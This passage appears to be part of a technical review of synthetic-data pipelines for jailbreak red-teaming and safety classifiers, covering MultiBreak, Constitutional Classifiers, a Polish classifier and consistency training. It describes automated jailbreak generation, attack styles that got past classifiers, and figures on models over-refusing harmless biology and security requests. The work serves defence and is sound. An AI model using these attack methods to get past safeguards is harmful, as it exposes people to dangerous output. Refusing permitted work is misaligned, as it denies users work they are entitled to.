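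The team gathered prompts from existing datasets and removed near-duplicates and prompts that rarely worked. That left 2,201 conversations as seeds and a pool of 3,010 harmful requests. They fine-tuned three small open models on the seeds and had them write conversations of three lengths for each request.

Four other open models served as targets, and two judges, Llama Guard and GPT-4o-mini, assessed every response. The loop then sorted the candidates into three groups:

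- It accepted a candidate if at least 75% of the verdicts were "harmful" and the candidate's embedding had a similarity of at least 0.5 to the original request.
- It sent a candidate for rewriting if it met the similarity threshold and the verdicts disagreed (a standard deviation of 0.2 or more), but fewer than 75% were "harmful".
- It discarded the rest.

Each candidate received eight verdicts, one from each of two judges on each of four targets, and needed six "harmful" verdicts to be accepted. The threshold for disagreement was so low that a single "harmful" verdict, which gives a standard deviation of 0.33, was enough to meet it. Every on-topic candidate with one to five successes therefore qualified for rewriting. The published algorithm tests rewritten prompts for success again but doesn't repeat the similarity check, so a rewritten prompt could be accepted even if its request had changed.

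Accepted prompts joined the training set for the next round, and the requests behind them left the pool. Removing those requests keeps the subjects varied, because the generators can't keep returning to a few easy requests. It also makes the pool harder each round, so the acceptance rate could fall even while the generators improve.

### MultiBreak's yield and variety

Song and colleagues tested the generators after each round on the same requests and against the same targets, so unlike in MART, a higher success rate means a better generator. Against Mistral-7B, one of the targets, prompts from an untrained generator succeeded 2% of the time and prompts from a fine-tuned one 25%. Within five rounds, one generator exceeded a 50% success rate against Qwen2.5. Success rates rose mostly in the early rounds and then levelled off.

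These are success rates, and the paper doesn't report how many candidates the loop accepted in each round. The final benchmark has 10,389 prompts covering 2,665 of the 3,010 requests, so 89% of the requests have at least one accepted prompt. The loop accepted a much smaller share of the candidates. If all three generators tried every request at three lengths, the first round alone produced 27,090 candidates, so the loop accepted at most 38% of candidates over the whole run. If the 10,389 prompts also include the seeds, it accepted at most 30%.

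Harder targets probably lowered the yield. In a separate run against OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, one generator produced 880 accepted prompts over three rounds. If the run used the same requests at three lengths each, that total is less than 10% of the number of candidates in the first round alone.

Song and colleagues measured variety by how evenly the prompts were spread over 26 harmful subjects, on a scale where 1 means perfectly even. MultiBreak scored 0.94, compared with 0.68 to 0.84 for four earlier datasets. But this score covers only the subjects of the prompts, and a defender also needs variety in the kinds of attack. Two of the seven kinds they counted, gradual escalation and the use of role-play or invented scenes, make up 91% of the prompts. Applying the same formula to the seven counts gives a score of 0.51.

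Some of this concentration comes from the format, since a benchmark of multi-message attacks will contain a lot of escalation. Without the same counts for the seeds or for each round, we can't tell whether training the generators increased the concentration.

Subjects were spread slightly less evenly across the paper's nine broad categories in the finished benchmark (evenness 0.91) than in the pool of requests (0.95). The share of medical, legal and financial advice rose from 8% to 25%, while fraud fell from 20% to 9%. Song and colleagues attribute the changes to how hard each category is to jailbreak.

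The judges may have contributed too. In a later comparison, two judges agreed on 91% of cases about financial theft but only 22% of cases about unlicensed legal advice. For two of the five models in a human check, Llama Guard, which helped decide what to accept, flagged more than half of the answers that people considered harmless. A judge that too readily labels advice harmful would skew the accepted prompts towards advice, as a biased judge could in SAP's loop.

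### Experiments that tracked success and variety together

The clearest evidence on this trade-off comes from later work that trains the generator with reinforcement learning instead of on accepted prompts. The generator writes a group of prompts for each request, and an update makes the successful ones more likely and the failed ones less likely.

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, alternately trained a generator and a target this way and found that the generator's prompts lost much of their variety. They thought this loss might leave the target weaker against unfamiliar attacks. Two published techniques for preventing this kind of collapse did not solve the problem.

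In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) measured the loss of diversity in a similar setup. The 14-billion-parameter generator was rewarded only for success. After each update, it wrote eight prompts for each of 26 test requests, and Tava calculated the average distance between the embeddings of prompts written for the same request.

The median success rate in training rose from 4% to 40% over 24 updates. In all three runs, the distance between prompts fell to 61–63% of its starting value. Near-duplicates rose from less than 5% to 13–21%. Requests framed as fiction or hypotheticals grew from 14% to 63% of the successful prompts.

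The prompts also grew longer, and longer prompts tend to have more similar embeddings. Among prompts of similar length, the distance between embeddings still fell to about 70% of its starting value, so length explains part of the drop but not most of it.

A second study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), tested whether variety falls because the improving target blocks most approaches and leaves the generator with only a few. Variety fell sooner when the target stayed fixed. After 12 updates, the generator facing a fixed target had kept 50% of its original variety, compared with 89% for the one whose target was also learning. By the 24th update, both were close to half. Each condition had only one run, so the exact timing could easily differ in another.

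The narrowing seems to begin with selection. Tava compared the successful prompts from the three earlier runs with all the valid prompts from the same update. The successful ones were more alike in all 72 comparisons, including the first, before the generator had learned anything. New prompts that resembled an earlier success were also 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than the others, which rewards the generator for staying close to what worked.

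This probably applies to MART and MultiBreak too, because both trained their generators only on successes. Any pipeline that does this trains each round on a narrower sample than the generator wrote. How much the output narrows depends on the amount of training, and a round of fine-tuning in MART or MultiBreak isn't equivalent to a single update in Tava's experiments.

A generator's success rate can also rise well before its prompts become less varied. In the run where both models learned, after eight updates the generator jailbroke the original target on 92% of test requests within eight tries, and its prompts were still slightly more varied than at the start. A developer who measured variety after each round could stop at about that point.

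Another option is to reward variety directly. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) added a variety term to a generator's training. The generator then succeeded slightly less often on familiar kinds of request but more often on unfamiliar ones, and its successful prompts were more varied than those of the untrained model. But the term made training collapse under some settings, including those that had worked best without it.

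Counting distinct successes would make the trade-off easier to see. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) groups similar successful prompts into clusters and reports the number of clusters alongside the attack success rate. It also trains a target model on one method's prompts and attacks that model with another method's prompts, which tests whether the variety is useful for defence.

Training the generator still yields more working prompts. At the success rates in Tava's first study, 1,000 candidates would give about 40 working prompts at the start and 400 at the end. Even at the highest rate of near-duplicates observed, removing them would leave more than 300. But most of those would use the same fictional or hypothetical framing, so a developer would benefit from keeping the working prompts from early rounds, when the generator was still trying other approaches. MultiBreak does this by adding each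 round's accepted prompts to those from earlier rounds.

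## Anthropic's classifiers trained on synthetic data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started from a list of rules, whereas the rapid-response study, WildJailbreak and MultiBreak all started from existing jailbreaks. The rules describe what Claude may and may not discuss in one dangerous field, such as chemical weapons, and other models turn them into labelled training examples.

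The Anthropic team used these examples to train two classifiers, one that reads the user's prompt and another that reads Claude's answer as it is written and can stop it partway. The team had also tried training the main model on successful attacks, but in early experiments what it learned didn't transfer reliably, for instance from ordinary text to code.

Anthropic's main concern was universal jailbreaks. Making a chemical weapon takes many steps, and somebody without training would need detailed, correct answers at nearly every one. A universal jailbreak might get them those answers, but one that works on one question in ten wouldn't.

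### From rules to labelled examples

Anthropic calls the list of rules a constitution. The published one, on chemical weapons, has a harmful section and a much longer harmless section. The harmful section covers acquiring, producing and weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals, and evading the controls on them. The harmless section lists ordinary chemistry, such as the chemistry of cooking, and everyday tasks, such as writing a film review. It also lists crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as making a fake ID.

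Those crimes are labelled "harmless" because this classifier only has to recognise chemical weapons, and Claude's own safety training covers the rest. In this dataset the word means "outside the forbidden subject", so a developer couldn't use the data as it stands to teach a model what to refuse.

The team turned the rules into data in four steps:

1. A helpful-only model wrote requests covering the categories in the rules.
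2. The same model wrote both harmful and harmless responses to each request.
3. Another model, working from a prompt, removed accidental refusals from the requests and the responses.
4. A set of transformations rewrote what was left in many different forms.

The generator writes each text for a known purpose, which determines its label, so no judge has to assign one. Pairing harmful and harmless answers on the same subject should also help the output classifier, because it can't separate them by subject alone.

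Step 3 matters because a refusal left among the answers labeled harmful would teach the output classifier to block refusals. Sharma and colleagues don't report how many texts they generated or how many this filter removed, so the yield is unknown. They deliberately left out some details to protect the system.

### What the helpful-only model did

A safety-trained model would probably have refused much of this work, as GPT and Claude models did when Huang and colleagues asked them for jailbreak variants. Anthropic used its own helpful-only model to write both the requests and the dangerous answers that the output classifier had to recognise. The team also used the model's unrestricted answers as a standard for judging whether a jailbreak had worked.

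Even helpful-only models occasionally refuse or drift off topic. Sharma and colleagues recommend removing refusals and off-topic text, because either can make the classifier worse.

Using one kind of model for so many jobs can create shared blind spots, as in SAP. The generator will produce few examples on topics where its knowledge is limited, and grading against a similar model's answers may not reveal the gap. Outside researchers without such a model would also find the work hard to repeat.

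The team used the same data to train classifiers from three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The version with only general pretraining did better than the safety-trained and helpful-only versions. The team thinks that later training gives a model a concept of harm that may not match the classifier's rules. For example, a safety-trained model may treat any discussion of explosives as harmful, even though the rules prohibit only some of it.

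### Transformations that multiply the data

A transformation changes the form of a text while keeping its meaning. The team used translation, paraphrase, known jailbreak styles and changes to the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model. They also combined these, so a request could be both translated and placed inside a role-play.

A transformation keeps the request and changes what surrounds it. This is close to the reverse of jailbreak proliferation, in which Peng and colleagues kept the strategy of an observed jailbreak and changed the request.

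The rules therefore replaced only some of the seeds. They determine which subjects the data covers, and a developer can add a subject before anyone has tried a jailbreak on it. But the jailbreak styles among the transformations still come from known attacks, so this classifier may be no better prepared than any other for a new style.

The prototype's training data included transformed versions of both harmful and harmless texts. The harmless ones should make the classifier less likely to treat a jailbreak-like format as proof of harm, which is also the purpose of WildJailbreak's look-alikes. Ciphers were an exception, since the input classifier learned to block any attempt to set up a code with Claude, regardless of the message's content.

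When a language model paraphrases a request or wraps it in a jailbreak, it can drop the request's harmful intent, as WildJailbreak's generators did. Sharma and colleagues describe a check for this on their test prompts but not on the transformed training data. Training on mild requests labelled "harmful" would push the classifier towards blocking harmless chemistry.

### More data and more variety both helped

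The team compared classifiers by the share of attacks they caught at a fixed false alarm rate. Larger classifiers caught more attacks, and training on more of the data also raised the share substantially.

Using more transformations generally helped too. The team ran that experiment with a quarter of the reference amount of training text, so the gains apparently came from variety rather than a larger dataset. Similarly, in the rapid-response study, more distinct variants improved the classifier even though the training set stayed the same size.

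The harmless half of the rules had a surprisingly large effect on robustness to attacks. In one experiment, the team removed the synthetic harmless examples but kept a general pool of harmless prompts and answers. Putting the synthetic examples back improved robustness by over 40%.

Harmless training examples can help a classifier block more attacks because of how a developer sets the blocking threshold. The developer decides how many false alarms are tolerable and then blocks as much as possible within that limit. If the classifier gives high scores to school chemistry questions, the developer has to raise the threshold to let them through, which also lets more attacks through. If it scores those questions correctly, the developer can use a lower threshold.

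The general pool couldn't serve the same purpose, presumably because few of its prompts were close to the forbidden subject. Removing any one of the three groups of harmless rules (ordinary chemistry, unrelated crimes or everyday tasks) made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier.

In early experiments, the team also reduced false alarms by repeatedly finding harmless subjects that were wrongly blocked, adding them to the rules and retraining the classifier.

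### Attack data that helped one system and not another

Sharma and colleagues also used automated red teaming, giving a helpful-only model a forbidden question and descriptions of known jailbreak techniques. The model first outlined a whole conversation and then filled in each stage, which produced longer and more complex attacks. The researchers added successful attacks to a pool of examples for later attempts, much as in SAP.

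At first, an attack counted as successful if the response was harmful and wasn't a refusal. Classifiers trained on all of these attacks blocked too many harmless prompts. Many of the attacks produced responses that didn't answer the original question, so they weren't effective jailbreaks and only added noise.

The team then added a stricter check, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each response with a helpful-only model's answer to the original question and accepted the attack only if the two overlapped enough. The comparison catches a change of subject that a harmfulness score alone would miss.

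These results seem to conflict with the rapid-response study, where a classifier trained on nearly unfiltered variants worked well. The difference may lie in what the classifiers had to learn. The rapid-response classifier had to recognise attack strategies, which even a failed variant can still display. Anthropic's classifiers have to recognise a subject, so an attack that has drifted away from the subject is a misleading training example. Sharma and colleagues also tested their classifiers on harmless chemistry, where this damage is easier to see than in general conversation. But they published no figures for the effect of the unfiltered attacks, so its size is unknown.

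The prompts from automated red teaming were all attacks, so the team balanced them with roughly as many harmless questions about dangerous subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. Together, the two groups usually made up less than 2% of the training examples.

This small addition improved the prototype, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team left it out of the later chemical-weapons system because early experiments suggested that the harmless questions were too close to the forbidden categories and made the labels unreliable.

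Sharma and colleagues don't explain why the same kind of data helped in one case and hurt in the other. One plausible reason is that the two systems used different rules. A general question about a nerve agent may be clearly permitted under one set of rules and borderline under another. A developer who reuses harmless examples after rewriting the rules would need to recheck their labels.

### Why the test set had a check of its own

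To test the chemical-weapons system, the team built jailbreaks around ten forbidden questions. They combined techniques from published research, attacks from their own prototype testing, and text transformations such as ciphers and translation. They tried the prompts on a helpful-only model and discarded those that did not produce a harmful response.

They also checked that each disguised question still asked for the same thing as the original. For each original question, a model listed the key topics in five helpful-only answers. The answer to a disguised version had to cover at least two of those topics, and at least a quarter as many as a typical helpful-only answer did.

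A helpful-only model suits this check because its failures are easy to interpret. When a safety-trained model doesn't give a harmful answer, either its training worked or the prompt was broken. A helpful-only model rarely refuses, so a failure usually means the prompt has lost its harmful request or become too garbled to follow.

Broken prompts are especially misleading in a test set, because a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it" (Anthropic, *Building strong safety evaluations*, 2026). If half the attacks in a test couldn't work on any model, a model with no defences would appear to stop half of them.

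A separate experiment by the team suggests how large this effect can be. They took a random tenth of the prompts that people had written while attacking the prototype, without filtering them first. Only about 16% drew a harmful answer from a helpful-only model, and about 14% from safety-trained Claude. Claude's safety training therefore seems to stop 86% of attacks on those prompts, compared with 14% on the filtered test set. The two sets also differ in subject and grading, so the filter doesn't account for the whole difference.

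Sharma and colleagues think the 16% was so low because people changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers. Human attackers, like generators, can lose the harmful intent of a request while disguising it.

Classifier training data needs this check less, because a badly encoded request for a weapon is still a request for a weapon. But the team recommends checking attacks from automated red teaming on a helpful-only model before training too, because the generator could stray further from the question.

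### What the first classifiers blocked

The final test used 5,681 attempts built from techniques and transformations that the training data didn't contain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the classifiers blocked 95% of them, compared with 14% without. No single transformation got answers to all ten questions.

This is strong evidence that the two classifiers work well together, but weaker evidence that the input classifier can recognise new disguises. The output classifier checks only Claude's answer, not the disguised prompt, and it did better on unfamiliar attacks than on familiar ones. The team suspects this is because many of the unfamiliar attacks garbled Claude's answers in ways that looked suspicious. The test also covers many kinds of attack but only ten underlying questions.

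The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 ordinary conversations from Claude.ai, which is 19 more refusals. They also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

The classifiers blocked an extra 3.4% of 1,000 chemistry prompts from WildChat, about nine times the overall increase. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, but 26% of the much harder ones in GPQA. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, so some of the problem may be that small classifiers can't judge advanced chemistry accurately.

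The earlier prototype was far too strict to release, refusing about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, because the team had put robustness first. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. It estimates that participants spent about 4,700 hours trying. None of their 113 reports answered all ten target questions with even half the detail of a helpful-only model's answers.

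That result is weak evidence about a usable product, because a system that refuses nearly half of all requests gives attackers far fewer answers to exploit. When the team applied its improved methods to the prototype's rules, refusals fell to about 1.74% and fewer of the old attacks succeeded. But people had designed those attacks for the prototype, and nobody had yet tried to break the new version directly. The team had expanded the harmless rules, the training data and the transformations and reset the thresholds, so the result doesn't show how much the training data contributed.

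Anthropic has since written that a bug bounty on its first-generation classifiers found one universal jailbreak. The original paper reports none, so the jailbreak presumably came from a later round.

### What the first version missed

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described further attacks that exploited two broad weaknesses in the first design. Some attackers scattered a forbidden request through a longer text that looked harmless. Others got Claude to disguise its answer, sometimes so well that it made no sense without the prompt.

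The team measured these weaknesses on a rebuilt version of the original system. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. The rebuilt system had 13 such vulnerabilities, including four attacks that worked on all eight questions.

The synthetic data evidently hadn't prepared the classifiers for these attacks, because its transformations covered known styles and attackers found others. But adding examples of the new attacks was not the main remedy.

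Instead, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two separate classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the prompt. They trained it by the same synthetic-data method and found that an ordinary input classifier could judge the two together without special training. High-risk vulnerabilities became about half as common. Training on the existing data had apparently enabled the classifier to recognise many of these attacks once it could see both the prompt and the answer. For example, scattered requests often became detectable when Claude started to answer, because the reassembled text resembled the ciphers that the classifier had already learned to block.

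The new classifier took about 50% more compute to run because a larger model now checked Claude's answers, so the team added a first stage that uses less compute. In the final version, a probe monitors Claude's internal activations and passes suspicious conversations, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier. The team trained its probes on roughly a quarter of the available conversations and found that using more did not help, although more data had clearly improved the full classifiers in 2025. A probe has far fewer adjustable parameters than a full classifier, which probably limits how much it can learn from extra examples.

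The table compares the four systems that the team tested.

| System | Attempts by attackers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The final version had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities after an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, but the counts are small. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The target questions and the payments to attackers also changed between some tests.

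Some attackers were more dangerous than the bounty participants. Experts working outside the program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without a probe, although this took considerable effort and automated tools.

The 0.05% figure comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, ending on January 1, 2026. Anthropic describes it as an 87% drop from the first system's 0.38%, but little of this drop came from the new design, since the rebuilt first design refused only 0.073%. A stricter limit on false alarms probably explains much of the drop. In 2025 the team allowed false alarms on up to 5% of single-message WildChat prompts, while in 2026 it set its classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The subjects covered and the way of counting refusals also changed, so 0.38% and 0.05% aren't closely comparable.

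Cunningham and colleagues suggested improving the data by adding attacks from automated red teaming, examples closer to real traffic, and synthetic examples aimed at the boundary between permitted and forbidden content. The harmless questions that Sharma and colleagues left out lay close to that boundary, so examples there would need particularly careful labeling.

### Later versions and rewritten rules

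Anthropic's most recent account of retraining a classifier from new rules is *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026). Claude Fable 5 had launched that June with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. After consulting experts inside and outside the company, Anthropic rewrote the rules to describe the allowed harmless uses in much more detail, made new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model.

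The main practical advantage of starting with rules is that a developer who wants to permit questions about lab results can write a rule and generate examples from it, without waiting to collect real conversations. The 85% figure doesn't measure how much more accurate the classifier became, because the old one was broad by design and some of the improvement comes from a decision to permit more. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally blocks harmful and dual-use biology, but doesn't give attack success rates from before or after the change.

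Over-refusal in biology was still considerable in the autumn. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks how models respond to a fixed set of expert-written biology prompts. In early November, the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to about 57%. Some of these prompts are borderline by design, and the model itself may have refused some of the unanswered ones.

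Anthropic also deliberately sets its classifiers to block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, so that an attack has to get past the margin before it reaches anything dangerous. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider margin in cybersecurity because the model is more capable there, although it reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

Independent testing suggests that the defences as a whole are strong. The research organisation FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that it did not break the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but broke those of two other leading models for under $300 each. This result doesn't measure the classifiers alone, because Fable 5 also has safety training and other protections.

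Automated red teaming has also improved since 2025. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October 2026 the company met its goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. It compared the method with bounties that ran from April to September on its biological-weapons classifiers. Such a method could supply the training attacks that Cunningham and colleagues wanted, if someone checks whether each attack still answers the original question.

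Rules can only cover harms that somebody has thought of. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look for other harms by having Claude rate the safety of each conversation right after responding. On Fable 5, with a false-positive rate of 1%, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had labeled potentially harmful. Since June 2026 it has also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, and the company has used it to improve its other classifiers.

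## A Polish safety classifier whose generator blocked most requests

Anthropic wrote its training data with a helpful-only model, which few other developers have. A team at Billennium used a commercial service to generate training data for a safety classifier for Polish text, and the service's content filter let through only 14 of 200 requests for prompts about self-harm. *Baszta*, the team's paper on the classifier, is unusual in publishing that count.

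The classifier is a small model (124 million parameters) that can give a text any of five labels: hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. The team took these categories from *Bielik Guard* (2026), which describes a rival Polish classifier. Volunteers labelled about 6,900 texts for Bielik Guard, so that project didn't need a generator that would accept its requests. It deliberately left out a jailbreak category, partly because recognising a jailbreak often takes more context than a single snippet provides.

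### Prompts written to match a test

The Billennium team's main test was Gadzi Język, a set of 520 harmful prompts in Polish derived from AdvBench. These prompts are commands that open with phrases meaning "Devise a strategy" or "Give a method", while most of the team's training texts were statements. The team therefore generated more commands for three of the categories.

| Category | Prompts made | Method | Reported losses |
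|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 340 | OpenAI's gpt-5-chat, through Microsoft's Azure service | Duplicates, not counted |
| Sexual content | 272 | The same model | 12 refusals |
| Self-harm | 200 | Templates, after the filter blocked the model | 186 of 200 requests |

The paper calls these prompts "jailbreak-style", but they are plain requests, since nothing disguises them. The seeds were really a few sentence openings.

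If the 12 refusals were the only losses, the yield for sexual content was 272 out of 284, or 96%. That figure is doubtful because, according to an appendix, the team made these prompts from templates too. Filling in a template can't produce a refusal, so a model must have written at least some of them. The crime count is also unclear, because the final training set lists only 286 synthetic crime prompts and the paper doesn't explain what happened to the rest.

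### What the team did about the filter

Only 7% of the self-harm requests passed the filter, so the team would have needed about 2,860 requests to get 200 prompts. Sending them would have been cheap, but the filter would probably have let through the mildest ones, which are the least useful for teaching a classifier to recognise harm.

The team respected the block and did not try to jailbreak the generator. They describe the filter as an ethical safety feature, but one that makes defensive datasets harder to build.

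According to Microsoft's *Limited access*, every Azure customer can adjust how severe a text must be before the filter acts, but turning the filter off requires approval. Only customers managed by a Microsoft account team or enrolled in an eligible programme can apply. Billennium used the standard filtering, and the paper doesn't mention an application for approval.

### What templates gain and lose

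For self-harm, a program combined verbs, targets, actions and contexts from lists into short commands. The program costs almost nothing to run and never refuses. Polish words change their endings depending on their role in a sentence, but whoever writes the lists only has to get each phrase right once. The lists also let the team control how much detail the prompts contained, and the team left out any description of methods.

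The labels are also almost certainly correct, because the team chose the harmful parts itself. Some combinations may still make little sense, and the paper doesn't describe anyone reading them.

The main loss is variety. The paper doesn't give the lengths of the four lists, but if each had ten entries, they would allow 10,000 combinations, and a set of 200 prompts would still use each entry about 20 times. Removing duplicates wouldn't help, since every prompt could be a different combination. During training, the team also altered spellings and added typing errors, but this doesn't vary the phrasing.

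A template also contains only the disguises its author thought of. WildJailbreak's generators could set each request inside a new story, but these templates produced bare commands. People who write about harming themselves may hint at it or mention it in passing, and a classifier trained on commands has few such examples to learn from.

With so little variety, a classifier may just learn the words on the lists. The team's comparison of its neural classifier with a simple statistical model suggests that this is a real risk. The simple model was trained only on counts of words and letter sequences, yet its F1 score on validation data averaged 0.868 across the five categories, close to the neural classifier's 0.911. F1 combines the share of harmful texts caught with the share of flags that are correct.

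### Results with and without the synthetic prompts

Removing all the synthetic data lowered the average F1 score on Gadzi Język from 0.633 to 0.472, the largest drop in any of the team's ten ablations (runs that each change one thing). Removing only the crime prompts lowered the score by 4.6 percentage points. The paper reports no run that removed only the self-harm prompts.

The closest substitute is a comparison of successive versions. These scores are optimistic because the team set each category's threshold using the same prompts it tested on.

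| Version | Change in training data | Crime | Sexual content | Self-harm | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Baseline | 0.675 | 0.650 | 0.708 | 0.569 |
| 0.2 | Rebalanced data, altered spellings | 0.985 | 0.500 | 0.778 | 0.603 |
| 0.4 | Synthetic crime prompts | 0.985 | 0.621 | 0.800 | 0.651 |
| 0.5 | Synthetic prompts in all three categories | 0.985 | 0.703 | 0.750 | 0.641 |

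Version 0.2 had already reached a crime score of 0.985 without the synthetic crime prompts, although the paper credits them with raising the score from 0.675 to 0.985. A classifier that labelled every prompt as crime would also score 0.985, because 505 of the 520 prompts carry that label. The crime scores therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the synthetic data helped.

The self-harm score fell from 0.800 to 0.750 when the team added the self-harm and sexual-content prompts. Only 31 test prompts concern self-harm, so a few of them could account for the drop, but the comparison provides no evidence that the templated prompts helped. The final version scored 0.820, but the team had also changed the training recipe.

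Because Gadzi Język contains no safe text, the final classifier labelled every safe text as crime when its thresholds were set on part of that dataset. The team then reset the thresholds on a mixture of safe and harmful texts, which reduced the share of safe texts wrongly flagged to 5.5%. With these new thresholds, the classifier flagged 90.6% of the Gadzi Język prompts. Bielik Guard flagged 67.5%, and HerBERT-PL-Guard, another Polish classifier of the same size, flagged 99.2%.

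Another test used Polish prompts that wrap a harmful request in role-play or fiction. The classifier's F1 score fell from 0.570 on unwrapped prompts to 0.551 on wrapped ones, while Bielik Guard's fell from 0.512 to 0.425. The team thinks its command-style training prompts explain the smaller drop. That is possible, but it didn't test a version trained without them.

The team acknowledges that it wrote the prompts in the style of its own main test, so results on that test may overstate how well the method works. It also acknowledges that it did not compare style-matched prompts with an equal number of random ones. Without that comparison, the 16-point gain from synthetic data could come from the style or just from having more examples in the smaller categories.

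### Refusal counts in other datasets

*PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives counts for eight generators used to make training data for hate-speech detectors. Three commercial models refused 96–100% of direct requests for hateful text. The prompts the project actually used did better, though results still varied widely.

| Generator | Share of prompts that gave usable text |
|---|---|
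| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.5% |
| Five small open-weight models | 67.1–99.2% |

The 1,243,040 prompts gave 791,283 usable texts, a yield of 64%. "Usable" means little more than "not refused by the model". Half the prompts asked for positive views of a group, and a panel of six judges labelled only 13.9% of the texts hateful.

If nearly all the hateful text came from negative prompts, GPT-4o-mini produced hateful text for about 5% of those prompts and Llama 3.1 8B for about 37%. Llama refused fewer than 1% of all its prompts, so almost all its failures on negative prompts were texts too mild for the judges to call hateful. Even when a generator rarely refuses, a developer has to check that its text matches what the prompt asked for. The mild texts were still useful here, because a detector also needs examples that aren't hateful.

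Some refusals contain no stock refusal phrases, so a project that searches only for those phrases will probably overstate its yield. Zhang and colleagues first searched for common refusal phrases, then ran a second check for subtler signs, such as a disclaimer or a general discussion of hate speech. The second check classed another 8.6% of outputs as refusals, including 14% of Claude's.

A generator can also decline for reasons unrelated to safety. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) describes a dataset that pairs photographs with questions that are harmful only in combination with the image. The generator declined to write a question for 93.2% of 122,218 photographs, almost the same share that Azure's filter blocked for Billennium. The reason was apparently that few ordinary photographs suit such a question. A more permissive generator could have solved most of Billennium's problem, but it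 wouldn't have helped much here.

Models without safety training can give very different results. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) used "uncensored" models to rewrite 200 harmful forum posts, and a moderation tool classified 184 of the rewrites as still harmful. Rewriting an existing post is easier than inventing a prompt, so this result isn't directly comparable with Billennium's 14.

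### Who has a willing generator

Large laboratories can make a helpful-only model, and so can some smaller companies. *AprielGuard* (2025), from the software company ServiceNow, reports generating unsafe text with Mixtral, an open-weight model, and "internally developed uncensored models". The resulting training set has about 131,000 unsafe examples. ServiceNow removed refusals and overly safe responses with a judge and keyword checks, but the paper doesn't report how many.

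*Model access for third parties*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, says that laboratories have seldom given outsiders helpful-only versions of their models. A commenter points out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for giving evaluators the version with the fewest safeguards. That provision covers people testing the model itself, not a company that wants to generate training data for its own classifier.

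Other programmes offer limited help. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) lists free credits from Anthropic for safety researchers, but the standard usage policies still apply. OpenAI offers more permissive models to vetted security teams through *Trusted access for cyber*, and has a similar programme for biology, the *Life science research special access program*. Neither programme was designed for a team that needs several hundred Polish prompts about self-harm.

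Closed models still refuse more often than open-weight models, at least in computer security. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tested ten models on security tasks that could help either attackers or defenders. Five of the seven closed models refused every request to demonstrate or exploit a software flaw, including 157 lower-risk requests for a demonstration. Of the three open-weight models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused five requests, MiMo V2.6 Pro refused ten and GLM 5.3 refused none.

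In the same tests, Claude Opus 4.8 refused more of the lower-risk demonstrations (93%) than the higher-risk ones (76%), so a defender can't safely assume that a model will answer a request because it is milder or has a harmless purpose.

Open-weight models are therefore the most practical option for most outside teams, but *Baszta* doesn't mention trying one. Such a model could have produced more varied self-harm prompts than the templates did, although someone would have had to check its Polish.

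A generator that complies too readily is also a problem if the dataset needs safe responses as well. *Aegis2.0* (2025), which presents a safety dataset, reports that Mistral-7B answered so many harmful requests that the data contained too few refusals. Gemma 2 27B, a model with more safety training, then wrote refusals and redirections, which added 5,200 prompt-response pairs.

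## Consistency training, which keeps only prompts that fool the current model

*Aegis2.0* needed a second model to write its refusals, but many models could write their own because they already refuse undisguised harmful requests. Consistency training takes a model's response to a plain request and trains the same model to give that response when the request is inside a jailbreak.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested the method at Google DeepMind on four open-weight Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They trained each model only on jailbreaks that had worked on it, so every model had its own set of accepted prompts.

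### Which prompts passed the filter

The team started with harmful requests from HarmBench and turned each one into several jailbreaks, for example by asking for role-play, adding text before or after the request, or hiding it in a long list of harmless requests. They then ran the model on every plain request and every jailbreak, and kept a pair only if the model refused the plain request and answered the jailbreak. This left 830 to 1,330 examples, depending on how readily the model refused.

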